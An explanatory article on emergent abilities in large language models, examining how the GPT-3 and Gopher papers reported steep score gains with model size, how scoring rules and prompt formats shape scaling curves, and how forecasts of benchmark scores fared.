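# What the GPT-3, Gopher and PaLM papers said about sudden capability gains from scale

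## Scaling curves and three kinds of statement about them

A language model is a computer system that predicts the next piece of text from the text before it. Between 2020 and 2022, OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, DeepMind on Gopher and Google on PaLM, all very large language models. Each company also trained smaller versions of its model to see how size affected performance. On many tasks, scores rose fairly steadily with size, but on some they barely changed across the smaller models and then rose steeply in the largest. Researchers soon began to call such cases emergent abilities. They still disagree about whether the steep rises are real changes in the models or results of the way people score them. This matters to developers, who would like to know what a larger model will do before they pay to train it.

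### Loss and the power law

Developers cut text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and train a model to assign a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, so that the model gives a higher probability to the text people wrote. The number of parameters is the usual measure of a model's size.

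Loss is the average penalty for assigning low probability to the token that comes next in a text. The penalty for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, which is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for one in a hundred. A lower loss is better. Researchers compute it on text kept out of training.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many models of different sizes and found that the loss followed a power law: multiplying the size by a given factor always multiplied the loss by the same fraction. For models with ample training text, trained nearly to the point where they stop improving, the fit was

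L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

where L is the loss and N the number of parameters, leaving out those that only encode the vocabulary and the positions of tokens. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. For a model of one billion parameters the formula gives a loss of about 2.38, for ten billion 1.99 and for a hundred billion 1.67. In terms of probability, the typical (geometric mean) chance placed on the right next token goes from 9% to 14% to 19%. Each tenfold increase in size buys a little less than the one before, and nothing in the curve is sudden.

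Most of that example is extrapolation, because the largest model in the study had about 1.5 billion parameters. The extrapolation held up well, though. The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), plotted loss against training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. The earlier trend continued for two more orders of magnitude with only small deviations.

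Kaplan and colleagues admitted that the law is a fitted curve with no settled theory behind it. They also knew that it had to fail eventually, since no model can predict human writing perfectly. Two of their formulas contradicted each other at around a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten. According to *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024), later studies got better fits by adding a constant that sets a floor on the loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, still classes the law as a local empirical model because the slope varies between experimental settings.

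### From loss to a test score

An accurate forecast of a model's loss is not enough to predict what the model can do. The loss is an average over every token in the test text, and few of those tokens depend on any one skill. Suppose that the answers to sums make up one token in a million. A model that went from assigning 1% probability to the right digits to assigning them 90% would have learned to add, but its overall loss would fall by only 0.0000045. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that repeating a training run with a different random seed shifts the loss by about 0.02, several thousand times as much. They wrote that smooth gains in loss may hide "seemingly qualitative changes in capability", just as the steady growth of a whole economy does not reveal the particular technologies behind it.

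Brown and colleagues were more optimistic and wrote that lower loss brought consistent gains across a broad range of language tasks. The two remarks are compatible, because scores can rise overall as loss falls even if scores on particular tasks don't follow that trend.

These papers usually use few-shot testing, in which the tester puts several worked examples into the prompt, adds a new question in the same format and lets the model continue the text, with no further training. For GPT-3, Brown and colleagues used as many examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100. They also ran one-shot tests, with a single example, and zero-shot tests, with only an instruction.

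Models are scored in two main ways. For a multiple-choice question, the tester takes the option the model rates most probable as its answer and reports accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly. For a question with a free answer, the tester may use exact match, which counts an answer only if every character is right. If a sum comes to 4,872, an answer of 4,871 scores zero, the same as a random string. A continuous metric, such as the probability the model gives to the right answer, would give partial credit.

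Every score also has a chance level, the score that random guessing would earn. It is 25% for multiple-choice questions with four options and close to zero for free answers graded by exact match. Scores near chance are hard to interpret because a model with a little relevant knowledge can score nearly the same as a model with none.

Two collections of tasks come up throughout the literature on steep gains. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced one of them, MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. Its 15,908 questions have four options each, and many come from practice papers for real examinations. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance at roughly 90%.

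BIG-bench is larger and looser, a collaborative benchmark of more than 200 tasks to which anyone could contribute. According to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), the benchmark's organisers wanted to extrapolate the future abilities of language models and complained that existing tests mostly covered things models could already do. A benchmark built on that principle will include many tasks on which current models score near chance, and these tasks have the most room for a sudden rise.

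Loss and score can follow different trends even on the same task. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gives direct evidence of this from six BIG-bench tasks, using LaMDA, another Google family of models. The smaller models scored near chance, but their loss on the correct answers was already improving with size. A scoring rule can therefore change the shape of a curve, which is the source of the later dispute over measurement.

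### The three model families

A model family is a set of models of different sizes trained in the same way. A scaling curve plots a score against model size within one family. The horizontal axis is usually logarithmic, so equal distances along it represent equal ratios of size. In the table, M stands for million and B for billion.

| Family | Developer | Year | Sizes in parameters | Training text | Source |
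|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 2020 | 125M, 350M, 760M, 1.3B, 2.7B, 6.7B, 13B, 175B | 300B tokens | Brown and colleagues |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 2021 | 44M, 117M, 417M, 1.4B, 7.1B, 280B | 300B tokens | Rae and colleagues |
| PaLM | Google | 2022 | 8B, 62B, 540B | 780B tokens | Wei and colleagues |

In *Scaling Language Models*, the Gopher paper, Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) trained all six models in the family on the same dataset for the same number of tokens, so that differences in score would reflect only scale. Scale here means both model size and training compute, which rise together because training takes about six operations per parameter per token, by the rule of thumb in Kaplan and colleagues. For the largest GPT-3 model, that gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.15 × 10²³ operations, close to the 3.14 × 10²³ that Wei and colleagues list.

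Comparisons between families lack this control. Wei and colleagues found 14 BIG-bench tasks on which the 62B PaLM model beat chance and the 175B GPT-3 model did not, although the PaLM model was smaller and had used slightly less compute. They suggested better training data and differences in design as possible reasons. Comparisons within a family have a different weakness, because the largest models are far apart in size. The Gopher family, for example, has no model between 7.1B and 280B.

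The model families were also tested on different benchmarks. The Gopher paper's 152 tasks included all of MMLU and 62 tasks from BIG-bench. The GPT-3 paper came out before either benchmark, so GPT-3's scores on them come from other researchers.

### Steep rises, missed forecasts and unforeseeable gains

GPT-3's results on MMLU show how one remark about a scaling curve can combine several claims. Hendrycks and colleagues tested four models, which they list at 2.7B, 6.7B, 13B and 175B parameters. The few-shot scores were 25.9%, 24.9%, 26.0% and 43.9%, where chance is 25%.

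One kind of statement describes measurements that already exist. Here, the score stayed flat over a fivefold increase in model size and then gained 18 points over the next thirteenfold increase. This is a jump, meaning a much larger gain between two neighbouring sizes than between the smaller sizes before them. Checking it means asking whether the test was large enough, whether models of intermediate size would show a more gradual rise, and whether another scoring rule would produce the same curve. Sampling error is not a serious concern, because with some 14,000 test questions it is under half a point.

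Saying that the rise departed from a forecast is a different kind of statement, because it requires a forecast. The simplest candidate is a log-linear projection, which assumes that each multiplication of size by the same factor adds the same number of points. Projecting from the scores at 2.7B and 13B gives about 26.2% for the 175B model, and the actual score was almost 18 points higher. The size of that gap depends on the projection used. A forecaster who expected scores to stay at chance level for a while and then climb in an S-shaped curve would have missed by less, or by more, depending on where they placed the climb.

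Jumps and missed forecasts can occur separately. A score that rises by ten points at every step and then stops rising will fall short of a log-linear projection without any jump. Gopher's MMLU score did jump, from near chance at 7.1B parameters to far above it at 280B, but readers of the GPT-3 results a year earlier had good reason to expect something like it.

The boldest claim is that nobody can predict such gains. It covers models that do not exist yet and every forecasting method, including those nobody has tried. One missed projection is weak evidence for a claim that broad, and a single reliable method would refute it. The claim is also vague until its author specifies what people cannot predict, which might be whether an ability will appear at all, the model size at which it will appear, or how high the score will go. For the GPT-3 family of models, for example, researchers had forecast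 the loss fairly precisely, but a straight-line projection would have missed the MMLU score.

The most influential definition in this field combines steepness with unforeseeability. Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, and infer that one cannot predict it "simply by extrapolating the performance of smaller models". This holds for a flat run of scores, since extending it would not show a later rise. Other evidence might still help predict the rise, such as the loss on the correct answers, the record of another model family or the judgement of an informed person. Wei and colleagues examined the loss on their six tasks and reported that it did not let them predict where the scores would take off. This was one attempt, and they left the question open for further research.

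Later summaries are often less careful. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of this literature, says the abilities appear abruptly at a certain scale and also refers to their "inherent unpredictability". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also introduces them as sudden, then adds that Schaeffer and colleagues have traced the suddenness to the choice of scoring rule. If Schaeffer and colleagues are right, some jumps disappear under a different score, but that doesn't establish whether anyone could have forecast the original score, which was the one people cared about.

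The GPT-3, Gopher and PaLM papers do not all make the same claims about their steep gains, so readers need to check each paper for all three kinds of statement: what rose steeply, what forecast, if any, the rise departed from, and what the paper concluded about larger models.

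## GPT-3: a jump in arithmetic inside a report of smooth progress

The steepest gains in the GPT-3 paper are in arithmetic. Brown and colleagues wanted tasks that required some computation and were unlikely to appear verbatim in the training text, so they wrote ten of their own. In eight, the model adds or subtracts two numbers of up to two, three, four or five digits. In another it multiplies two numbers below 100, and in the last it evaluates an expression with three single-digit numbers, such as 6 + (4 × 8).

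"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" tested all eight models in the GPT-3 family on the same 2,000 random problems for each arithmetic task. Each problem was a question in plain English, such as "What is 48 plus 76?". In the few-shot setting, 50 solved problems came before the question. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the right answer exactly.

With those 50 examples, the 175B model got every two-digit addition and 98.9% of the two-digit subtractions right. It scored 80.2% on three-digit addition and 94.2% on three-digit subtraction. Accuracy fell to 25–26% on four-digit problems and 9–10% on five-digit ones. The model scored 29.2% on multiplication and 21.3% on the problems with three numbers. The next largest model, at 13B, solved two-digit additions and subtractions about half the time and scored under 10% on everything else. In the caption to their plot of these results,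 Brown and colleagues called the difference between the two models "a significant jump".

### Scores at every size

An appendix to the paper gives scores for all eight models. The table below shows the percentage of correct answers on three of the tasks. For two-digit addition, it also includes the results with no examples and with one example.

| Task | Examples in prompt | 125M | 350M | 760M | 1.3B | 2.7B | 6.7B | 13B | 175B |
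|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 0 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.7 | 0.85 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 15.4 | 76.9 |
| Two-digit addition | 1 | 2.0 | 0.55 | 3.15 | 4.0 | 12.1 | 19.6 | 73.0 | 99.6 |
| Two-digit addition | 50 | 2.0 | 4.1 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 55.5 | 100.0 |
| Three-digit addition | 50 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 8.4 | 80.4 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 50 | 1.35 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 2.85 | 4.25 | 6.1 | 7.05 | 29.2 |

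Three-digit addition fits the caption well. The score stayed below 1% up to 6.7B parameters, then reached 8.4% at 13B and 80.4% at 175B. (The main text has 80.2%, a difference of four problems in 2,000.) Sampling error on these scores is about one point at most, so it cannot explain the rise.

Two-digit addition improved sharply at a smaller model size. The few-shot score rose 44 points between 6.7B and 13B and about as many again between 13B and 175B, but the first step is slightly less than a doubling of model size and the second is an almost fourteenfold increase, or nearly four doublings. Per doubling, the score rose by about 46 points in the first step and about 12 in the second. The 100% ceiling limits the second figure, but the steep rise had clearly begun before the largest model. Harder sums rose later, with three-digit addition gaining 8 points per doubling in the first step and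 19 in the second, and multiplication gaining 1 and then 6.

The GPT-3 family has no model between 13B and 175B parameters, so the scores don't show whether three-digit accuracy jumped at a particular size in that range or climbed steadily through it. Researchers later got much smoother curves for GPT-3's arithmetic by giving partial credit for nearly correct answers.

The prompt also affects the shape of the curve. The 13B model solved 15.4% of the two-digit additions with no examples and 73.0% with one. A single solved sum can hardly teach a model to add, so the 13B model must already have had some ability that it didn't show without an example. Part of its low score came from not recognizing what kind of answer was expected. Oddly, the same model did worse with 50 examples than with one. Brown and colleagues wrote that accuracy is somewhat lower with fewer examples, which is true of the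 175B model, but they did not comment on this exception. Format can't fully explain the small models' low scores, because the 1.3B model solved only 4% of the two-digit additions even with an example.

For the largest model, examples helped most on the longer sums. *A survey on GPT-3* (2022) reports that the model solved 4.0% of four-digit additions without examples and 25.5% with them, while its score on five-digit additions rose from 0.65% to 9.3%.

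### Calculation or memory

GPT-3 was trained on web text that might have included many of the sums. To check this, Brown and colleagues searched the training data for the three-digit addition problems in their test, written either with a plus sign and an equals sign or with the word "plus", and ran the same kind of search for subtraction. They found 17 of the 2,000 addition problems and 2 of the 2,000 subtraction problems. Memorising all 17 would account for less than one percentage point of the model's 80% score on addition. They also read through wrong answers and often found mistakes such as failing to carry a 1, which suggests errors in calculation more than in recall.

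This is good evidence that GPT-3 was not answering three-digit sums from a memorized table, but the search covered only a few ways of writing a sum, and Brown and colleagues did not report a search for the two-digit problems. Their definition allows only 10,000 two-digit additions, compared with a million three-digit ones, so the web could plausibly contain most of the two-digit ones.

Later work also suggests that GPT-3's arithmetic depended partly on how familiar the numbers were. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of experiments on language models, reports a strong correlation between a model's accuracy on arithmetic and how often the numbers involved occur in text. It also notes that GPT-3 could do some very long sums with familiar-looking numbers, such as 12345678 + 87654321, but did poorly on large numbers in general. Column addition works equally well on common and rare numbers,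 so GPT-3 may have learned only a partial procedure that worked best on numbers it had often seen.

*Exploring Generalization Ability of Pretrained Language Models on Arithmetic and Logical Reasoning* (2021) reports a separate trial of GPT-3 that found the same drop beyond three digits. The model handled addition and subtraction up to 1,000 perfectly, but got only particular cases right beyond that. This was a brief case study, so Brown and colleagues' 80% on 2,000 problems is the better estimate for three-digit addition.

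Arithmetic without written working stayed hard for much later models. In tests from *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 76.6% on addition and 14.2% on multiplication with minimal reasoning, meaning little or no intermediate text before its answer. With maximal reasoning, it scored 98.4% and 97.8%. These figures aren't comparable with GPT-3's because the scoring required the first 15 significant digits to match. But GPT-5's multiplication score rose by more than 80 points with more working, and Brown and colleagues' test asked GPT-3 for the answer straight away.

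### Late rises outside arithmetic

Some language tasks also showed little progress until the largest models. The next table gives few-shot scores, in per cent, from the same appendix for two of these tasks and for three whose scores followed other patterns. Scores in the first two rows are rounded to the nearest whole number.

| Task | Chance | 125M | 350M | 760M | 1.3B | 2.7B | 6.7B | 13B | 175B |
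|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (does one statement follow from another?) | 50 | 52 | 48 | 47 | 51 | 56 | 50 | 61 | 73 |
| ANLI, round 1 (follows, contradicts or neither?) | 33 | 32 | 33 | 31 | 33 | 34 | 33 | 33 | 37 |
| Removing symbols from inside a word | near 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 2.2 | 4.2 | 6.6 | 11.0 | 27.3 | 67.2 |
| Reversing a word | near 0 | 0.0 | 0.05 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
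| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | near 0 | 7.0 | 16.3 | 26.5 | 32.1 | 42.3 | 51.6 | 57.5 | 71.2 |

RTE and ANLI both test natural language inference, the ability to tell whether one piece of text follows from another. ANLI is harder because its makers, over three rounds, chose questions that had fooled earlier models. All the GPT-3 models below 175B scored close to chance (33%) on it, even with examples in the prompt.

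The largest model did not do much better on the first two rounds, scoring 36.8% and 34.0%. Its best result was 40.2% on round 3, where Brown and colleagues saw "signs of life". They estimate the standard deviation on that round at 1.2 points, so a score seven points above chance is not noise. That is nearly half the gap between chance and the best specialised model at the time, which scored only 48.3%. On round 1, where the best specialised model scored 73.8%, GPT-3 closed less than a tenth of the gap. GPT-3's score on ANLI therefore rose above chance, but the gain was far smaller than on three-digit addition.

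On RTE, the few-shot score rose from 60.6% at 13B to 72.9% at 175B. Brown and colleagues wrote that only the largest model did convincingly better than random in any setting, but their appendix doesn't quite support this. With no examples, the 13B model scored 62.8% and the 175B model 63.5%, which are nearly the same and well above the 50% expected from guessing. The test had only 277 questions, so the sampling error is about three points, and the few-shot gap of 12 points is probably real but uncertain in size.

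Leaked test questions do not seem to explain the rise on either RTE or round 3 of ANLI. A bug in Brown and colleagues' filter had left some benchmark text in the training data, and retraining would have cost too much, so they rescored the model on only the questions that shared no long run of words with that data. Both scores barely changed.

The symbol task asks the model to recover a word such as "succession" from a version with a random space or punctuation mark between each pair of letters. Brown and colleagues remarked on the upward slope of the scores at the largest size. Here too the last step looks steeper than it is, because the score rose about 17 points per doubling of model size between 6.7B and 13B parameters, but only about 11 per doubling between 13B and 175B.

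### Smooth trends and flat lines

Late rises like these are exceptions in the paper. Brown and colleagues reported "relatively smooth scaling" for most tasks, whether they gave the models no examples, one or many. On TriviaQA, a typical case, the score rose with every increase in model size. The last increase brought the largest gain, but by then the gain per doubling of model size had roughly halved, from an average of 7.6 points to 3.6. Translation into and out of French, German and Romanian also improved steadily with size.

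"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" also reports an average over 42 benchmarks, which rises steadily with model size when the prompt contains no examples and faster when it contains some. The paper warns against treating this average as a rigorous measure, and it could easily hide a jump in a handful of tasks. Scores on a single task can move sharply between neighbouring model sizes, even far below the largest model, and some of these changes reverse. On LAMBADA, where the model has to supply the last word of a passage, the few-shot score rose from 40.4% to 63.2% between 350M and 760M, fell to 57.0% at 1.3B and then reached 78.1% at 2.7B.

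Loss changed more smoothly than any other measure, although Brown and colleagues thought its power law might be bending slightly. Going from 13B to 175B parameters multiplied the three-digit addition score almost tenfold, but it brought no unusual change in the model's average ability to predict text.

Some tasks didn't improve at any size. The 175B model reversed only 0.44% of words correctly, and even that may overstate its ability, since some of the successes could have been palindromes such as "kayak". The models probably struggled partly because they receive text as tokens, which average about 0.7 of a word, rather than as individual letters. Brown and colleagues noted this problem for all their word-scrambling tasks. It can't be a complete barrier, because the same model removed inserted symbols from two words in three.

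The other flat result is on WiC (Word-in-Context), where the model has to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest model scored 49.4%, where random guessing would score 50%. Brown and colleagues tried several other phrasings of the question, and none worked well.

Brown and colleagues suggested that GPT-3's weak results on WiC, ANLI and some reading tests could be due to its processing text from left to right. Its internal representation of each word can draw only on the words before it. In their WiC prompt, the question about the shared word came after both sentences, so the model had processed them before it received the question. A bidirectional model, such as Google's earlier BERT, can use the words on both sides. Brown and colleagues suggested that this might help on tasks that require looking back and comparing two passages.

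The evidence for this explanation is thin. A version of BERT with additional training on WiC scored 69.6%, but that training gave it a large advantage over GPT-3, which saw only 32 examples in a prompt. Brown and colleagues presented the idea as a conjecture and did not train a bidirectional model of comparable size, which would have been the proper test. RTE also involves comparing two passages, and GPT-3 came within three points of the specially trained BERT on that task. Wei and colleagues later reported that a larger left-to-right model did beat chance on WiC, so reading in one direction does not by itself prevent a model from doing so.

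### What Brown and colleagues expected from larger models

The most general warning in the paper's limitations section is that scaling up language models might "eventually run into (or could already be running into)" the limits of training a model only to predict text. Brown and colleagues gave several reasons. The training objective weights every token equally, regardless of its importance. A useful assistant may need to pursue goals as well as predict words. And a model trained only on text has no exposure to video or physical interaction, so it lacks much of the context that people have.

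The GPT-3 paper concluded that scaling pure prediction "is likely to hit limits" and that developers would probably have to add something else. It suggested learning the objective from people, using reinforcement learning (training by reward), and adding other kinds of data such as images. Someone who accepted this forecast of diminishing returns in 2020 would have expected more disappointments than surprises from larger models.

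In that section, Brown and colleagues also said they did not know whether a model learns a new task from the examples in its prompt or merely recognises one it learned during training, a doubt that bears more directly on the jumps. They thought the answer might vary by task. Unscrambling words seemed likely to be learned from the prompt, while translation had to be learned during training. They were noncommittal on arithmetic, writing that the examples helped the model adapt to the task "or at the very least" recognise it.

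If the examples teach the model a new skill, a jump in the few-shot score means the larger model is better at learning from examples. If they only help it recognise a skill it already has, a smaller model may have much of the same skill but fail to connect it with the question. The 13B model's score on two-digit addition rose from 15% with no examples to 73% with one, which favours recognition in that case. The same model failed at three-digit addition even with 50 examples, and the simpler explanation there is that it lacked the skill.

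Brown and colleagues did not write in their limitations section that gains from scale are unpredictable. The closest they came was noting that the model's decisions are hard to interpret and that its performance varies more than people's does. Both remarks are about how a finished model behaves, not what the next one will be able to do.

In their section on broader impacts, Brown and colleagues described malicious use as hard to anticipate, but they attributed this to people repurposing models in ways developers did not intend, not to sudden new abilities. They treated the underlying progress as a trend. In their experiments, people's accuracy at telling generated news articles from real ones fell from 76% for the smallest model to 52% for the largest, where guessing would give 50%, and they fitted a power law to the decline. They expected that researchers would eventually build models reliable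 enough to attract more serious misuse. They also saw preliminary signs that larger models were less prone to errors caused by gender bias.

Despite the jump in arithmetic, the GPT-3 paper's conclusion describes the results as "roughly predictable trends of scaling in performance", and its list of contributions credits Kaplan and McCandlish with initially predicting that a giant language model would keep improving. Elsewhere, Brown and colleagues called making models and datasets much larger a "still promising" path, citing GPT-3's improvement on the LAMBADA benchmark. They were responding to critics who had argued, partly from small earlier gains on LAMBADA, that it was not the way forward.

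These claims are about the general direction. They are consistent with a rise from 8% to 80% on three-digit addition but don't imply one. The paper contains no numerical forecast for any of the ten arithmetic tasks, so "jump" in the caption describes a pattern in the scores, not a departure from a forecast. Brown and colleagues came closest to extrapolating from a late rise in scores when they wrote, about RTE and ANLI, that language models were "only just beginning to show signs of progress".

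## Gopher: uneven gains and an open question about reasoning

Brown and colleagues commented on GPT-3's steep gains only in passing. Rae and colleagues devoted a section to the effect of size, measuring how far Gopher, with 280B parameters, outscored the best of the five smaller models in its family on all 152 of their tasks. Gopher did well on some tasks where every smaller model had scored close to chance. On others, many of them in mathematics and logic, it did no better than models a small fraction of its size.

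### Gopher against the best smaller model

For each task, Rae and colleagues took the highest score among the models up to 7.1B and calculated by what percentage Gopher exceeded it. On a school reading test called RACE-h, for instance, the 7.1B model scored 30.6% and Gopher 71.6%, a relative gain of 134%. Gopher gained nothing on 16 tasks, up to 25% on 57 and more than 25% on the remaining 79. (Those 79 tasks are 52.0% of the total, not 51.2% as printed.)

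The models shared a dataset and token count to isolate the effect of scale, but the two largest stored their parameters in a less precise number format than the others. The team later found that this format had reduced performance somewhat, because small updates left many parameters unchanged. If anything, this lowered Gopher's scores. According to the model card, a standard summary of a model's uses and limits, DeepMind could not afford to train Gopher more than once, so nobody knows how much its score on any single task would have changed in a second run.

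Relative gain is an awkward measure of suddenness. A rise from 5% to 10% counts as a 100% gain, but a rise from 80% to 90% counts as only 12.5%. Twenty of the tasks are scored on text prediction in bits per byte, a form of loss that leaves little room for large relative gains. The comparison also doesn't distinguish a steady climb from a late jump, so the 79 tasks may include both.

The next table gives percentage scores for four model sizes. The last two columns show the points gained per doubling of model size from 1.4B to 7.1B (2.3 doublings) and from 7.1B to 280B (5.3 doublings).

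| Task | 417M | 1.4B | 7.1B | 280B | Per doubling to 7.1B | Per doubling to 280B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure of Speech Detection | 1.8 | 9.1 | 12.7 | 52.7 | 1.6 | 7.5 |
| RACE-h (high-school reading) | 27.2 | 26.0 | 30.6 | 71.6 | 2.0 | 7.7 |
| RACE-m (middle-school reading) | 26.2 | 25.0 | 31.8 | 75.1 | 2.9 | 8.2 |
| MMLU average | 25.7 | 27.3 | 29.5 | 60.0 | 0.9 | 5.8 |
| BIG-bench average | 36.8 | 37.8 | 41.3 | 54.0 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
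| General Knowledge | 27.3 | 36.4 | 53.0 | 93.9 | 7.1 | 7.7 |
| TriviaQA | 8.6 | 18.8 | 36.1 | 57.2 | 7.4 | 4.0 |
| Temporal Sequences | 20.9 | 21.9 | 25.4 | 19.0 | 1.5 | −1.2 |

### The steepest gains

Figure of Speech Detection, a BIG-bench task, showed the largest relative gain. Rae and colleagues reported a 314% increase, from 16.8% for the 7.1B model to 52.7% for Gopher, but a rise from 16.8% to 52.7% is only a 214% increase. Their appendix gives the 7.1B model 12.73%, which does yield 314%, so the 16.8% is probably a misprint. All six scores in the appendix correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 55, so Gopher apparently got 29 questions right and the 7.1B model got 7. Sampling error can't explain a difference that large, but it leaves the exact size of the gain uncertain by several points.

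The section also singles out Logical Args, Marketing and Medical Genetics. Marketing and Medical Genetics are MMLU subjects. The 7.1B model scored 27.4% and 24.0% on them, about the same as guessing, while Gopher scored 83.3% and 69.0%. Logical Args is weaker evidence because, judging by the scores, the test had only 22 questions, of which the 7.1B model answered 3 correctly and Gopher 13.

General Knowledge and RACE-h each gained 41 points between 7.1B and 280B. The General Knowledge gain barely qualifies as a jump, because the score had already been rising by about 7 points per doubling of model size and continued at much the same rate. RACE-h had gained almost nothing up to 7.1B. On TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer, the gain per doubling fell by nearly half at the largest size, as it did for GPT-3.

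Across BIG-bench as a whole, Rae and colleagues saw a "step change" between the 7.1B model and Gopher on 41 of 51 task categories. The categories overlap heavily, so these are far fewer than 41 independent observations. The average score over the 62 tasks rose faster towards the largest model, but only from 1.5 to 2.4 points per doubling of model size. As with GPT-3, the two largest models are too far apart in size to show whether performance jumped or rose gradually.

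A late rise also appeared outside the 152 tasks. The team showed the models a few labelled examples, then asked them to classify online comments as toxic or not. The smaller models did no better than chance, and some did worse. With 20 examples, Gopher reached an AUC of about 0.76, meaning it would rank a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen harmless one about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

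Gopher's loss gave no obvious reason to expect these gains, including the leap on RACE. Between 417M and 7.1B parameters, loss roughly followed a power law on the team's text-prediction benchmarks, but on many of them Gopher's loss was noticeably worse than the power law implied. On Curation Corpus, a summarisation dataset, extending the trend from the 1.4B and 7.1B models gives a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of about 6.1, but Gopher's was 7.75. Rae and colleagues suggested that either Gopher needed more training or the power law bends at this scale.

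### How the format of the question changed the curve

RACE consists of reading passages with multiple-choice questions from school English exams. On the high-school part, Gopher scored slightly above crowd workers (69.4%) but well below the estimated human ceiling (94.2%). The smaller models had learned from the same text and failed, so Rae and colleagues concluded that data alone could not explain the result. Size alone can't explain it either, since Megatron-Turing, a 530B model from Microsoft and Nvidia, scored only 47.9%.

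The RACE prompt listed the options with letters, and the model's answer was the letter it rated most probable. According to a footnote, the team also tried the method Brown and colleagues used for GPT-3, which leaves the options out of the prompt and compares the probabilities of the full answers, adjusted for how likely each answer would be without the question. Under that method the smaller models did better and Gopher did worse. Part of the jump therefore seems to reflect the ability to match an answer to its letter, which the small models may have lacked even when they partly understood the passage. The footnote gives no scores, so we can't tell how much of the 41-point gain would remain under the other method. The difference in methods also makes Gopher's lead over GPT-3, which scored 46.8% on RACE-h, harder to interpret.

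TruthfulQA is a benchmark of 817 questions, chosen because some people would answer them falsely, for example because of a popular misconception. Random guessing would score 22.6% on the multiple-choice version. Rae and colleagues tried four kinds of prompt, with the following results in per cent.

| Prompt | 1.4B | 7.1B | 280B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question-and-answer prompt from the benchmark's creators, options hidden, no examples | 22.5 | 25.3 | 27.3 |
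| DeepMind's prompt, options hidden, no examples | 20.4 | 21.5 | 25.3 |
| DeepMind's prompt, options shown, no examples | 21.7 | 23.0 | 29.5 |
| DeepMind's prompt, options shown, ten examples | 22.0 | 22.9 | 43.7 |

With the creators' prompt, the score rises gradually, without a jump. With ten examples, the two smaller models score at chance and Gopher scores nearly twice as high. All four rows use the same models and questions. Sampling error is about 1.5 points, which supports the claim that Gopher was the first model in the family to do clearly better than guessing, although the 7.1B model's 25.3% in the first row is borderline.

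Only the largest model benefited consistently from examples in the prompt. Rae and colleagues thought this agreed with the GPT-3 paper and wrote that successful few-shot learning "emerges at a particular model scale for different tasks". On this reading, the steep part of the bottom row shows that Gopher was better at using examples, and is weaker evidence about whether it knew more true answers than the 7.1B model did.

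The result also reversed an earlier trend. In four other model families, including GPT-3, larger models had given less truthful answers on this benchmark, presumably because they were better at imitating what people write. Rae and colleagues guessed that many of those families would also become more truthful at larger scale. They acknowledged that some of the contrast might be due to their different prompts, or to the benchmark's creators having picked questions to trip up GPT-3 in particular. They added that the limits of better language models are hard to judge, because changes in data and training can bring new capabilities over time.

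### What forecasters had expected on MMLU

Unlike any task in the GPT-3 paper, MMLU had a numerical forecast of future scores. Hypermind, a platform where people compete for prizes by predicting events, had asked forecasters for the best score any system would reach by given dates. The highest published score at the time was 48.9%, from UnifiedQA, an 11B model with additional training on question answering. In September 2021, the forecasters (73 in the body of the Gopher paper, 77 in its appendix) predicted, on average, 57.1% by June 2022 and 63.4% by June 2023.

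Gopher's 60.0% is almost halfway between the two forecasts. If progress had followed a straight line between them, the field would have reached that score around December 2022, about a year after Rae and colleagues published it. The forecasters were too cautious, but some of their error may have come from not knowing about Gopher. Its model card dates it to December 2020, so it may already have existed when they made their estimates.

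The forecasters still came much closer than a straight line drawn through the results of the family's 1.4B and 7.1B models, which gives 34.5% at 280B, 25 points too low. They could also use GPT-3's 43.9%, which is not part of this projection.

Their later estimates were less accurate. The best score in June 2022 was about 68%. *AI forecasting two years in* reports that a year later GPT-4 scored 86.4%, 23 points above the forecast. The contest covered every kind of improvement, including better data and training methods, so these errors can't be attributed to scale alone.

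### Where scale did not help

The appendix lists 17 tasks on which some smaller model matched or beat Gopher, one more than the count in the main text. Fifteen are in BIG-bench and two in MMLU. (Rae and colleagues wrote that Gopher led on 41 of the 62 BIG-bench tasks, but their table shows it leading on 47.) The paper labels 9 of the 17 as mathematics or logical reasoning. More than a third of the 25 tasks in those two groups showed no gain, compared with about 6% of all the others.

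On most of the 17 tasks, the apparent decline is too small to be meaningful. On Abstract Algebra, Gopher scored 25%, which is exactly chance, and the 7.1B model scored 28%. The discussion of scale lists this task under BIG-bench, but it is an MMLU subject. On Mathematical Induction, Gopher's score works out to two fewer correct answers out of 66 than the best smaller model's. On a set of graduate-admission reading questions, the score fell from 50% to 27%, but that is a difference of only five correct answers, from 11 to 6.

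Temporal Sequences is the clear exception. Gopher scored 19.0%, the lowest in its model family, while the 44M model, more than six thousand times smaller, scored highest at 30.2%. Judging from the scores, the task had 990 questions, enough to make sampling error small. The paper doesn't explain the result.

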